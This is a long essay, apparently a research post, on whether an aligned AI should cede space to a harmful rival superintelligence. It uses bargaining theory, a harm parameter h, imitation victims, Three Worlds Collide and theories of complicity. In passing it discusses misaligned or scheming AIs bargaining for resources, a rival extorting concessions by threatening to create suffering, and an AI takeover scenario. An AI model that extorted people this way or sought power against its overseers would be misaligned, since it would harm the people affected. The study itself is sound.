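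Fearon argues that rational states go to war for two main reasons even though a better settlement exists. One is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about how well the Japanese army would fight. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan for winning by revealing it.

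A harmful rival makes this problem worse by leaving less room for error. At even odds, with a fifth of everything at risk, the aligned AI can overestimate its chance of beating a paperclip maximizer by 25 percentage points before a deal becomes impossible. Against a rival with *h* = 9, the margin is only 2.5 points. A first-strike advantage has a similar effect. If attacking rather than defending raises a side's chance of winning by more than 2.5 points, no split at *h* = 9 will keep both sides from attacking.

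Superintelligence may not prevent such failures of information, because *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that they come from the incentive to keep secrets rather than from a lack of ability. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AIs of roughly human ability, and expects these failures to be especially likely there because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Two superintelligences might understand each other better, but they would also be better at bluffing.

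Fearon's other reason is that the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal. A state in decline may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Territory can cause the same problem when it is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A deal that divides galaxies could raise the same problem, since they are a much bigger source of power than islands. Goldstein thinks rapid jumps in AI capabilities could also make promises hard to trust.

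There is more reason for optimism on this point when the parties are superintelligent. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, and Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's scenarios is meant to be such a contract.

### How they might divide the difference

Both sides usually prefer many possible deals to war, so they still have to choose one. Tomasik uses the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would expect from fighting.

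Tomasik's example pits deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, against animal welfarists, who want to get rid of the suffering in them. For each side, total victory is worth 100 and defeat 0. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, so they would lose little by giving up many insects. With the trade-off curve Tomasik assumes, Nash's solution gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88.

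In the small model, Nash's solution is the midpoint of the acceptable range. The aligned AI gets 50% of space from a paperclip maximizer, 55% from a rival with *h* = 1, and 59% from one with *h* = 9. A more harmful rival gets less space because the aligned AI has less to lose by refusing the deal. But the extra space doesn't make up for the harm, and at *h* = 9 the deal is worth −3.1 to the aligned AI.

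Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists gain from trade even if fighting is free, because they care about different features of the same world. In the small model the only thing to gain is what war would have destroyed. (A deal that changes how the rival pursues its goal could create gains like those in Tomasik's example.)

Some agents would rather gamble than split resources. Tomasik imagines one that believes the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it prefers a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Such a rival might refuse a split that an ordinary paperclip maximizer would accept, though Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare.

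### How large could *h* be?

The results depend heavily on *h*, and the best-known attempt to estimate something like it is a short blog post, Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman imagines computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy ("hedonium") and others designed to do the same for pain ("dolorium"). By symmetry, his default guess is that the two are equally efficient. If the aligned AI filled its share with hedonium, the rival filled its own with dolorium, and pleasure and pain counted equally, *h* would be about 1.

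People tend to expect pain to be stronger than pleasure because it is in animals. Shulman's explanation is that a deadly injury reduces an animal's expected number of offspring by more than a single sex act increases it, so evolution made the pain of injury more intense than the pleasure of sex. A designer who sets pleasure to the maximum has no such reason to make it weaker than pain.

A commenter, Gwern, replied that there are far more ways for an organism to be dead than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to induce while pleasure is hard. Perhaps good states are intrinsically more orderly and take more resources to maintain. Shulman answered that pain goes with disorder in animals because it evolved to signal damage, and that artificial minds needn't work this way. Another commenter argued that a mind that cares about the outside world and has accurate information about it can't be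 satisfied until someone has arranged the world well. This seems a good objection for anyone who thinks happiness has to be based on truth, but it doesn't affect someone who values pleasure alone.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question is clear enough to answer. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, when nobody has said what a unit of either would be. He adds that even if the two kinds of computer ran equally efficiently, the one that produces pain might be easier to build. They could also produce equal totals while the worst pain was much more intense than the best pleasure, which would matter to people especially concerned about extreme suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* goes further and describes views on which no pleasure goes beyond perfect contentment. If contentment is only the absence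 of suffering, the aligned side does no positive good with its share, and *h* has no finite value.

Symmetry also requires both sides to be equally single-minded. Most people don't want to fill space with hedonium, and Shulman thinks computers that do anything else would matter far less to a hedonistic utilitarian. If humanity used a hundredth of its share for hedonium and the rest counted for almost nothing, *h* would be about 100 against a rival that made only dolorium, and the break-even share would be 99%. A rival that makes misconfigured minds isn't optimising for pain, so its *h* could be well below 1.

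Shulman separates how much pain a computer can produce from how much that pain matters, but *h* combines the two. Someone who believes pain matters a hundred times as much as pleasure should multiply *h* by 100, even if Shulman is right about the engineering. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, contains a similar calculation. If rivals use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats, and bads and goods count equally, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If bads count a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing. The small model gives the same results for a 99% share: 0.98 at *h* = 1 and −0.01 at *h* = 100.

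### A ceiling on goods but not on harms

So far, we have assumed that the value of goods and the badness of harms both grow in proportion to resources. A bounded view may cap only the value of goods, since doubling any amount of suffering seems to make it twice as bad.

Suppose that all the good humanity could ever do is worth as much as one well-used galaxy, and that harms have no such limit. If the rival takes a quarter of the 20 billion reachable galaxies and *h* is 1, the harm it does is five billion times as large as the most good humanity could do. The future would be better than an empty universe only if *h* were less than one in five billion.

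On a view like this, a worthless rival is easy to make a deal with, because humanity needs so little space. With a harmful rival, the aligned AI cares most about keeping the rival's territory small. If each side is equally likely to win a war, and war would destroy a fifth of everything on average, the rival can expect to end up with 40% of space by fighting. It won't accept less than that in a deal, and the aligned AI will accept barely more, so a 60–40 split is almost the only deal they can agree on. The ceiling therefore makes a harmful rival nearly as hard to bargain with as a sign-flipped AI, even when the rival doesn't care what humans do.

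Forethought works through several combinations of ceilings and floors. Its cases concern resources used to carry out threats, not resources ceded in a treaty, but most of the reasoning still applies. Suppose goods and harms are measured on separate scales, and the floor on harms is as deep as the ceiling on goods is high. A large civilisation will then probably reach both, and the total will be zero at best. A treaty with a harmful rival would guarantee this outcome. If the ceiling is worth 1 and the floor −1, a war that leads to the ceiling with probability *p* and otherwise to the floor is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so the aligned AI should fight if its chance of winning is better than even.

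That is a strange result, and Forethought gives a good reason to distrust the view behind it. On this view, once there is enough suffering to bring the world close to the floor, adding vastly more makes the world almost no worse, so some small good would justify it. For example, giving a billion more galaxies to a torturer who already had a few would do almost no further harm.

A treaty with a harmful rival is much less alarming on views that add goods and harms into one total before applying the ceiling, as long as the total is positive. With a 60% share, that requires *h* to be below 1.5. At 1.4, the surplus is worth 800 million well-used galaxies, and the future is as good as it can be. At 1.6, there is a deficit of the same size, and nothing limits how bad that is. It would be reckless to sign a permanent treaty that depended on estimating *h* so precisely.

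People who aren't sure which of these views is right may still need to give extra weight to the harms. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 on each of three views. The worst is worth −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad. If each view is equally likely to be right, the worst future is worth about −3,300 on average. Averaging this way treats the stakes as equal on every view, which Forethought argues against. Even so, it finds that most of the views it considers are sensitive to small amounts of deliberate harm, and concludes that preventing such harm is worth considerable sacrifice.

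### Threats and broken promises

The model assumes that the aligned AI knows *h*, which it may not, and that *h* is the same whether the rival gets its territory by treaty or by force. A threat breaks the second assumption. For example, a paperclip maximizer might threaten to fill its territory with suffering (*h* = 1) if it has to fight and wins. At even odds, war would then be worth nothing on average to the aligned AI, so a deal giving it any share of space would be better. Without the threat, it would have insisted on at least 40%.

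A rival with a worthless goal could therefore extort more than a rival with a harmful goal could get by honest bargaining, if its threat was credible. The paperclip maximizer doesn't want suffering, and would have to give up paperclips to produce it. Forethought expects threats of harm to be more effective than threats to withhold something good, because they give more leverage for the same resources. It also suspects that people with the right values are less likely to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A commenter on Shulman's post worried that hedonium and dolorium would tend to appear together, because a powerful group that cares about pleasure gives its rivals a reason to threaten it with pain.

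The model also assumes that both sides keep their promises. Tomasik notes that this would be hard to verify over intergalactic distances. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years across, so a message from its edge takes 55 million years to reach the centre, and settlers in a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors. He suggests dividing up space before the first probes leave, or settling every galaxy with a mixture of factions that can restrain each other. Both ideas require the settlers' goals to stay the same for billions of years, which he thinks would be very difficult to ensure.

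Cheating by a harmful rival would also do more damage. The aligned side would lose 1 + *h* for each galaxy the rival seized, compared with 1 for each galaxy seized by a paperclip maximizer. At *h* = 9, the loss would be ten times as large.

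## Can a deal give a harmful rival what it wants without the harm?

So far, the two sides have bargained only over how much space each gets, but they could also bargain over what the rival does with its share. In the small model, the best deal with a rival at *h* = 9 is worth −3.0, almost entirely because of the suffering in the rival's 40% of space. If the rival did something harmless there instead, the same split would be worth 0.60.

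Vojta Kovarik's *Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* (August 2026) proposes research on how people could make deals with AIs that share only some of their goals. Kovarik, a mathematician and game theorist, gives as his most extreme example an entity whose only goal is to torture puppies. He thinks simulated puppies that aren't conscious might satisfy even this apparent mortal enemy. The entity might also count as torture something that does the puppies no harm, or is even good for them. His footnotes suggest dog shows and playing fetch.

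With imitation puppies, the rival's territory would be worthless instead of harmful. Kovarik says we might still think it a waste for the rival to control a large part of the universe. But he doesn't think people who had created it by accident would be obliged to destroy it if they could find a workable arrangement.

The arrangement can't rely on tricking the rival, because a superintelligence would know that the puppies felt nothing. The rival would have to value the imitation anyway.

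### What an imitation would cost

Suppose the rival values a galaxy of imitation suffering a fraction *c* as much as a galaxy of real suffering. If it fights at even odds, with a fifth of everything at risk, it expects to get 40% of space. It needs 0.4/*c* of space to do as well from imitations alone. The table shows the best deal the aligned AI could get from a rival with *h* = 9.

| Value of imitation to rival (*c*) | Rival's space with imitations | Rival's space with real suffering | Aligned AI's space | Value of deal |
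|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 25% | 0% | −2.25 |
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 60% | −3.00 |

When *c* is below 0.4, even a universe full of imitations isn't enough for the rival, so some of the suffering has to be real. Replacing part of it with imitations can still be worthwhile. The aligned AI loses 1 + *h* from a galaxy of real suffering and 1/*c* from the imitations that replace it, so it gains from the swap whenever *c* is greater than 1/(1 + *h*). At *h* = 9, the aligned AI should accept almost ten galaxies of fake torture to prevent one galaxy of real torture.

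These figures assume that the rival settles for the least it would accept, but it could probably get more. Suppose it finds imitations almost as good as real suffering. War is worth −3.2 to the aligned AI, so it gains a great deal from any painless deal, and Nash's bargaining solution gives the rival nearly all of space. The aligned AI gets roughly zero, which is still much better than the −3.1 it gets from Nash's solution when the rival insists on real suffering. At *h* = 1, switching from real suffering to imitations lowers the aligned AI's share from 55% to 30% but raises the deal's value to it from 0.10 to 0.30.

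So a rival with only a slight preference for real victims could demand a great deal for giving them up, which looks a lot like extortion. Kovarik admits that it is often hard to tell bargaining power from a threat. He wants a system that rewards honest negotiation without giving anyone a reason to invent threats, but he doesn't claim to have one.

### Giving up what matters least

Sometimes most of the harm comes from parts of a goal that the rival hardly cares about, like the insects in Tomasik's example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists. If the two groups are equally strong, fighting is worth 50 out of 100 to each. The welfarists could instead offer to get rid of only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with insects that the big animals don't depend on, and to keep some members of every species.

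Some ecologists might also accept lifelike robot animals that stop feeling pain when a predator eats them, or virtual wildlife whose simulated brains skip the computations that cause suffering. Tomasik guesses that a package like this would be worth about 60 to each side.

The ecologists give up many insects and some authenticity. The welfarists give up on helping the other 40% of the animals, so a lot of suffering remains. That 40% would presumably include the large, majestic animals, since the ecologists care about them most.

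In a similar example from Tomasik, a robotics company trains its robots with an algorithm that is very effective but makes them suffer. After a long fight over a ban, the legislature lets the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company gives up the uses that matter least to it, but the robots in the crucial jobs still suffer.

Even some of the ecologists might not accept robots. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who thinks respecting nature includes respecting its painful killings. To someone with that view, a gazelle that feels nothing when a lion catches it may be a poor substitute, even though he doesn't value the gazelle's suffering for its own sake.

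### The Babyeaters' bargain

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he wrote to illustrate points about morality, contains a much more elaborate compromise. A human ship meets the Babyeaters, crystalline aliens who may have a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew learns that "babies" is a mistranslation and the victims are more like preteens. They can talk, they protest and scream as their parents eat them, and they take about a month to die.

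The Babyeaters love their children and aren't sadists. They believe that overcoming this love is the holiest of sacrifices. Their ancestors couldn't feed all the young in the tribe's pens, so they punished any parent who spared a child. Honour and friendship later evolved out of the same emotions, and the Babyeater word for "good" literally means eating children. They now have the technology to give birth to only one child at a time but have chosen not to use it.

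A third species then arrives, the Super Happies, who are far more advanced than the other two. They have abolished suffering among themselves, and they feel the suffering of others as their own. They are horrified by the Babyeaters, but also by humans, who still let their children feel pain. They propose that all three species change:

| Species | What it must change | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|
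| Babyeaters | Eat children only before they become conscious; give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two other species that also eat infants |
| Humans | Give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; have extra infants and eat most of them just before they become conscious | Super Happies who make art that humans like and have a sense of humour; a Super Happy form of intimacy |
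| Super Happies | Seek pleasure in more complex ways; learn art and humour; have extra infants and eat most of them just before they become conscious | Neighbours who no longer suffer |

The Babyeaters' part of the deal closely resembles the imitation puppies. The children would still run away, scream and make simple spoken objections, but they wouldn't become self-aware until after the hunt. Akon, the human commander, finds the whole proposal remarkably fair. The Super Happies are strong enough to impose whatever they like, yet they offer humanity more than the humans had thought of offering the Babyeaters.

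The Babyeaters refuse, and the Super Happies destroy their ship and prepare to change the species by force. Akon is inclined to accept on humanity's behalf. The story then has two endings. In the "normal" one, the deal goes ahead. A quarter of the crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and many parents on Earth kill their children and themselves before the Super Happies arrive. Akon is terrified but goes through with the change, and lives happily ever after.

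In the "true" ending, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity knocks Akon out and takes over the ship. The crew blow up the star of a human colony with 15 billion inhabitants, because the only route from the aliens to the rest of humanity runs through it. The colony has time to evacuate fewer than a tenth of its children. The rest of humanity stays as it is, and the Super Happies can still reach the Babyeaters and save their children.

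Readers disagreed about which ending was worse. One complained that a life without suffering that included eating unconscious infants didn't seem bad enough to justify killing 15 billion people. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* argues that the usual reasons for dreading a life of pure pleasure don't apply to the Super Happies, because they have friends, create things and make discoveries. Another reader thought the deal absurdly one-sided, since people care far more about remaining themselves than about alien jokes and paintings.

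The story is a thought experiment, so it can't show how aliens or AIs would bargain. But it shows that a compromise can remove a terrible harm and still require something that many people would rather die than accept. To save the Babyeater children, the deal only needs to change the age at which their parents eat them. Humans would have to eat infants purely to compensate the Babyeaters, who have turned the deal down.

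An aligned AI could avoid that horror by giving galaxies to its rival instead. The three species trade changes to their values, whereas the treaties in the AI Futures Project's scenarios divide territory and let each side keep its values. Even a treaty that gave up a great deal of territory would leave people as they are.

But the demand that humans give up pain puts them in the position of the harmful rival. The Super Happies can't see what anyone would lose, since humans would keep art, stories and love, and their children don't want to be in pain. Many humans in the story still find the prospect unbearable. A rival might feel the same way about an imitation that seems adequate to everyone else.

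One reader suggested switching pain off by default but letting people turn it back on if they chose. That would protect children and leave adults free to keep what they valued. It is a better offer than the Super Happies' because it is based on what exactly each side objects to.

### When the rival would refuse

The Babyeaters' culture suggests why they might refuse. They value the sacrifice of a child they love, and a child with no mind may not be much of a sacrifice, even if it screams. They also use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy", so an offer to spare the children would sound like an offer to do wrong. Tomasik notes that people often become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, but may compromise in return for another sacred value. The Super Happies seem to have understood this, since they offered to take up the practice themselves, but their offer didn't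 persuade the Babyeaters.

If a rival wants actual suffering, *c* is zero and an imitation is worth nothing to it. A sign-flipped AI is the extreme case, because it would object to any substitute that people preferred.

A rival may also want its victims to know what is happening, perhaps so that they will admit defeat or fear it. Some rivals might accept conscious actors who had agreed to play the part and knew they were safe. But if the victims must believe they are in danger, their fear will be real, and the imitation will still be harmful.

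A further problem arises if the rival accepts imitations but cares about their quality. A cartoon puppy almost certainly feels nothing, but the rival might value it very little. A simulation that copies a puppy's brain in detail would be worth more to the rival, but would also be more likely to suffer. If the rival has 40% of space and real victims would mean *h* = 9, the deal is better than an empty universe only if the chance that the imitations suffer as much as real victims is below one in six. An aligned AI might sensibly offer the rival extra galaxies in exchange for accepting cruder puppies.

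### Which near misses would accept a correction?

The easiest harm to remove is probably suffering that the rival never wanted. If a paperclip maximizer uses frightened robots because they are 1% more efficient than calm ones, it could switch to calm robots and do equally well with 40.4% of space instead of 40%. Any suffering of the office creatures in the race ending of *AI 2027* might be nearly as easy to remove. An AI that wants their approval has no obvious reason to care whether they are secretly miserable, so it could agree to make them content or unconscious.

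The AI in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds example is harder to predict. If it had only made a factual mistake about which brains are happy, somebody could tell it, and it would correct the mistake without wanting anything in return. But a superintelligence would probably have found such a mistake long before anyone negotiated a treaty. If it is still making depressed minds by then, it must want minds of that design. What it would want in return for getting rid of the depression then depends on how much of the design it has to change, which could be a small detail or nearly everything.

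This rival has a big advantage over the puppy torturer because its substitute would be healthy minds. People value those, so the galaxies it fills with them aren't wasted. Suppose it considers a galaxy of healthy minds half as good as one of depressed minds. An aligned AI should gladly give it two galaxies to fill with healthy minds in exchange for one it would have filled with depressed minds, since people would count all three galaxies as well used.

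A sadist would refuse corrections like these, but a rival that looks sadistic may not want real victims. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the models seem to have learned their malice from villains in text. If such a model somehow became a superintelligence with a lasting goal, that goal might be to hurt people or just to act like a villain. A rival that only wanted to act like a villain could perhaps be satisfied by doing so forever among mindless puppets. Nobody has tested whether a goal learned this way would be so easy to satisfy, and it would be unwise to count on it.

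### Why the price may be higher

The rival has a reason to lie about *c*. If it really values an imitation at 0.8, it needs 50% of space, but it can ask for 80% by claiming the figure is 0.5. This is Fearon's problem of private information again, except that the rival is hiding what it wants rather than how well it can fight. Kovarik suggests a "negotiation box", in which a delegate from each side bargains in a secure environment. Only the result comes out, and both sides then wipe the delegates' memories. This might make the rival more willing to reveal what it would accept, because the other side couldn't use the information later. It wouldn't stop the rival's delegate from exaggerating inside the box.

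The rival also needs a larger share if it doubts that the aligned side will keep its word. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats the value of a deal as roughly the product of each side's gains and credibility. If any of these factors falls to zero, the deal fails, but a generous offer can make up for low credibility. Suppose the rival values imitations at 0.8 and thinks it has an 80% chance of receiving its share and a 20% chance of receiving nothing. It then needs 0.4/(0.8 × 0.8), or 62.5% of space, instead of the 50% it would need if it had no doubt.

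Satisfying a rival that always wants more takes an especially large amount of resources. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* expects that misaligned AIs not yet able to take over may require a huge amount in return for a deal if their goals grow with resources. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a short overview of this research, lists "cheap-to-saturate goals" among the assumptions that deals typically require. A rival content with one planet of imitation puppies would need almost none of the available resources, but the rival in the small model wants as many galaxies of them as it can get.

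A suitable imitation may not exist when the two sides sign the treaty. Kovarik proposes that an independent organisation could hold resources in trust for an AI until somebody finds a good way to compensate it. In a treaty with a harmful rival, the trust could keep the rival's galaxies empty until then. For the aligned AI, this would be as good as filling them with mindless puppies. The rival would want a larger share if it counted the wait as a loss or doubted that anyone would find a substitute it liked.

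A ban on real suffering would also be harder to enforce than an ordinary split. Besides making sure that neither side crosses the border, Consensus-1 would have to inspect the rival's computers for as long as the treaty lasted and tell whether the puppies in them felt anything.

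## Does ceding resources to a harmful rival make one complicit?

If the rival insists on real victims, or if nobody can tell whether its imitations feel anything, minds may suffer in its territory for as long as the treaty lasts. The aligned AI wouldn't be hurting them itself, but it would have agreed to let the rival have the space and might have helped guard the border. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, and whether the aligned AI is complicit depends a lot on what it does under the treaty.

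### More than complicity, and less

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, give an unusually detailed account of complicity. Chiara Lepora is a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. The book begins with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora whether he should use condoms when he raped somebody. She said yes, since this might at least save the victim from an infection or a pregnancy, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

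People who carry out a wrong together do something worse than complicity. Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for the result. The lookout in a gang of bank robbers is a co-principal, because keeping watch is part of the robbery. Someone can also be mixed up with wrongdoers without affecting what they do. Their précis of the book *On complicity and compromise* gives the example of pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past, which may be unsavoury but isn't complicity. Accomplices contribute to a wrong without carrying out any part of it.

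The book also distinguishes complicity from related ideas. Conspirators make a wrongful plan together, collaborators go along with someone else's plan, and people who connive deliberately ignore wrongdoing. Ignoring it becomes complicity when doing so has an effect, for example when burglars strike again because they know a neighbour won't report them.

Someone is responsible for a contribution if they made it voluntarily and not by accident, knew it would contribute to what somebody else was doing, and knew that this was wrong. Ignorance is no excuse for someone who should have known. The contributor doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aim. If you give Sam a match and know he will use it to kill a man, you are complicit even if you only wanted to give him a match.

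Lepora and Goodin deliberately set a low bar. Someone who meets their conditions has "a case to answer", but may have a perfectly good answer. According to a review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, they hope people who notice early that they need a justification will be less likely to drift into something worse. An aligned AI that knowingly gave galaxies to a torturer would have a case to answer, unless the rival had left it no choice.

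### How much blame?

A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes their measure of blame as

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *P*).

*R* is the accomplice's responsibility, which depends on the three conditions. *B* is the badness of the wrong, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *P* is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. If *R* is zero, so is the blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame. An accomplice who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose at all can still deserve blame, because the first part of the formula doesn't include *P*.

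The size of the contribution depends on six things:

| Feature | The contribution is larger when… |
|---|---|
| Centrality | there are few likely ways for the wrong to happen without it |
| Proximity | few other choices or accidents come between it and the wrong |
| Irreversibility | nobody can undo its effects |
| Timing | it comes early enough to matter, or helps an ongoing wrong to continue |
| Planning role | the accomplice helped to make the plan |
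| Responsiveness | the accomplice adjusts to events to keep the plan working |

Lepora and Goodin define an act's centrality more exactly as the share of the possible ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the act would be necessary. If an aligned AI hands over a galaxy that the rival would have had a 90% chance of seizing anyway, the handover is necessary only in the other 10% of cases, so its centrality is 0.1. Centrality depends on what the AI could have expected beforehand. Similarly, a back-up assassin contributes to a murder even if the first assassin doesn't miss, because the first might have missed.

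The formula has no units, so it can't measure how much blame a treaty deserves. But because it multiplies *B* and *C*, even a small contribution to an enormous wrong can deserve a lot of blame, and a treaty that covers billions of galaxies could contribute to a wrong that large.

The formula also separates how bad an act is from how much blame the agent deserves. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim shoots the woman. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. A rival that obtains galaxies by threatening to kill everyone on Earth likewise bears much of the blame.

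Even a blameworthy contribution may be the right thing to do, because the formula only measures what counts against it. Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort and used his position to protect Jewish workers. Lepora and Goodin think people in such situations should admit that they are contributing to something wrong, and not excuse themselves by saying that they mean well. (Some people think that certain acts are wrong whatever they achieve.)

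### The Rwandan camps

The book's main real-world case is the refugee camps that followed the Rwandan genocide of 1994. In about 100 days, soldiers and militias killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. When a Tutsi-led army took power in July, the killers fled to neighbouring countries and took hundreds of thousands of Rwandans with them, some under threat. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2003) uses MSF's records to recount how aid organisations rushed to fight a cholera epidemic in the camps in Zaire. Once they had contained it, they realised that people responsible for the genocide were running the camps. These leaders diverted aid, threatened refugees who wanted to go home, and prepared to reconquer Rwanda.

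Lepora and Goodin identify the main wrong as the use of civilians as a human shield. They conclude that the aid agencies were complicit in the plain sense of the word, because the agencies knowingly contributed to it. The agencies didn't commit the wrong themselves, and they weren't collaborators, since they hadn't adopted the militias' plan. One nurse said, "I close my eyes and I treat people", which sounds like conniving, but the agencies as organisations knew that the militias would take some of what they brought.

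Their contributions differed a lot in size. The worst mistake was to set up the camps without separating militias from civilians. The militias couldn't have used the camps in this way if the UN refugee agency had kept them out, as international law required. The mistake was practically impossible to reverse, because nobody could separate the two groups once they had settled, and everyone who entered received a refugee's legal protection. The agency later let militia leaders draw up the lists of who should get food. When security got worse, it hired 300 people with the power to arrest suspects and let the camp leaders choose them.

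Giving out food and water during the epidemic was different, because it contributed to the wrong only if the militias diverted the supplies and might have needed them to carry on. The diversion was serious. According to The Moscow Times' *Rwanda Gangs Take Over Aid Groups Retreat*, UN officials estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the refugees weren't getting enough food or other help. Aid workers feared that the diverted supplies were feeding some 30,000 soldiers who were retraining nearby, or paying for weapons.

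In November 1994 the aid groups in Zaire asked the UN Security Council for an international police force to separate the refugees from the killers, but did not get one. MSF's French section left the camps by December because it refused to strengthen the killers or make them look legitimate. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because the refugees still needed help. The Belgians tried to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, and the Dutch gathered evidence to put pressure on governments. Little improved, and the two sections left at the end of 1995.

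Lepora and Goodin think the agencies were right to provide medical help at the height of the epidemic, even though doing so made them complicit. They don't say the same of everything the agencies did later. Help that saves many lives in July may be hard to defend in December, when fewer people are dying and the militias are stronger.

### Joining in without making a difference

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) bases responsibility on taking part in a harm rather than on making a difference to it. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk about the book, describes his challenge to two common assumptions, that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could control whether it happened. Members of large groups can often say truthfully that they neither made a difference nor had control. For example, hundreds of planes bombed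 Dresden in the Second World War, and one fewer might have changed very little.

Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, sets out Kutz's answer. People act jointly if they have roughly the same goal in mind and each voluntarily does something as part of achieving it. Each then shares responsibility for the outcome, even if their own part made no difference and they didn't want the outcome. For example, an airman who opposed a bombing raid but flew because he feared a dishonourable discharge still acted jointly with the others.

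Lepora and Goodin object that this conflates contributing with participating. Somebody who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Katz agrees, and argues that an act can be a contribution even if it makes no difference. Suppose ten thousand strangers throw rocks at a man at the same moment, and ten rocks would have been enough to kill him. No single rock was necessary, but it would be odd to say that none of the throwers helped kill him. So an aligned AI can't escape the charge of complicity just by pointing out that the rival would probably have got the territory anyway, although this does make its contribution less central.

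*Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) discusses US government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that the laws against torture didn't cover many of the government's prisoners. Kutz thinks much of the abuse would have happened without the memoranda, and some of it may have happened before they were written. He still considers the lawyers morally tainted by the abuse, because he thinks an accomplice's act only has to be one that could have made a difference. In *Complicity and causality*, Gardner (2006) finds it puzzling that anyone could be implicated in a wrong without causally contributing to it.

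Since Lepora and Goodin also count contributions that might have mattered, the two accounts often agree in practice. They differ over a treaty that both sides design together. If the rival's project is tormenting minds, the aligned AI contributes to it without sharing it. But the two AIs may also have a joint project of ensuring that each controls its own space undisturbed. On Kutz's account, both would then share responsibility for what that project allows the rival to do.

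### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think that harming somebody is harder to justify than letting them come to harm. In the philosopher Philippa Foot's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a person does harm by starting a harmful process or by keeping one going when it would have stopped. A person allows harm by removing something that would have stopped the process or by failing to step in. Foot connected this distinction with rights, because our right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than our right to be helped.

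The best-known objection comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If he is right, an aligned AI that stands by while a galaxy suffers can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't help cause the suffering.

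Frances Kamm replies that Smith and Jones aren't quite equal. She thinks that if killing one of them would bring the boy back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan points out that a difference might matter in some situations and not in others. Warren Quinn's reply is more useful for a treaty. He argues that doing harm takes a stronger justification than allowing it, but that either may be equally bad without a good reason. Smith and Jones had no good reason. An aligned AI trying to prevent a war does have one, so the difference between doing and allowing harm could decide whether its reason is good enough.

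It may also matter that the bargainer is an AI. Kamm observes that some arguments for the distinction between doing and allowing harm rest on the victim's moral status, and those apply equally to people and machines. Others rest on protecting the agent's own point of view, and might not apply to a machine that has no experiences. Such an AI couldn't excuse its inaction by saying that it had its own life to lead. It could still say that the people it represents have lives to lead, and that they would suffer the losses from a fight.

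### Four acts, from standing by to standing guard

An aligned AI could make a concession by not attacking a rival in territory the rival already holds. On Foot's account, this is only a failure to step in. On Lepora and Goodin's account, it isn't complicity unless the restraint encourages the rival. The closest parallel in the Rwandan case is the Security Council's failure to provide police, which was a serious failure but a different kind of act from feeding the militias.

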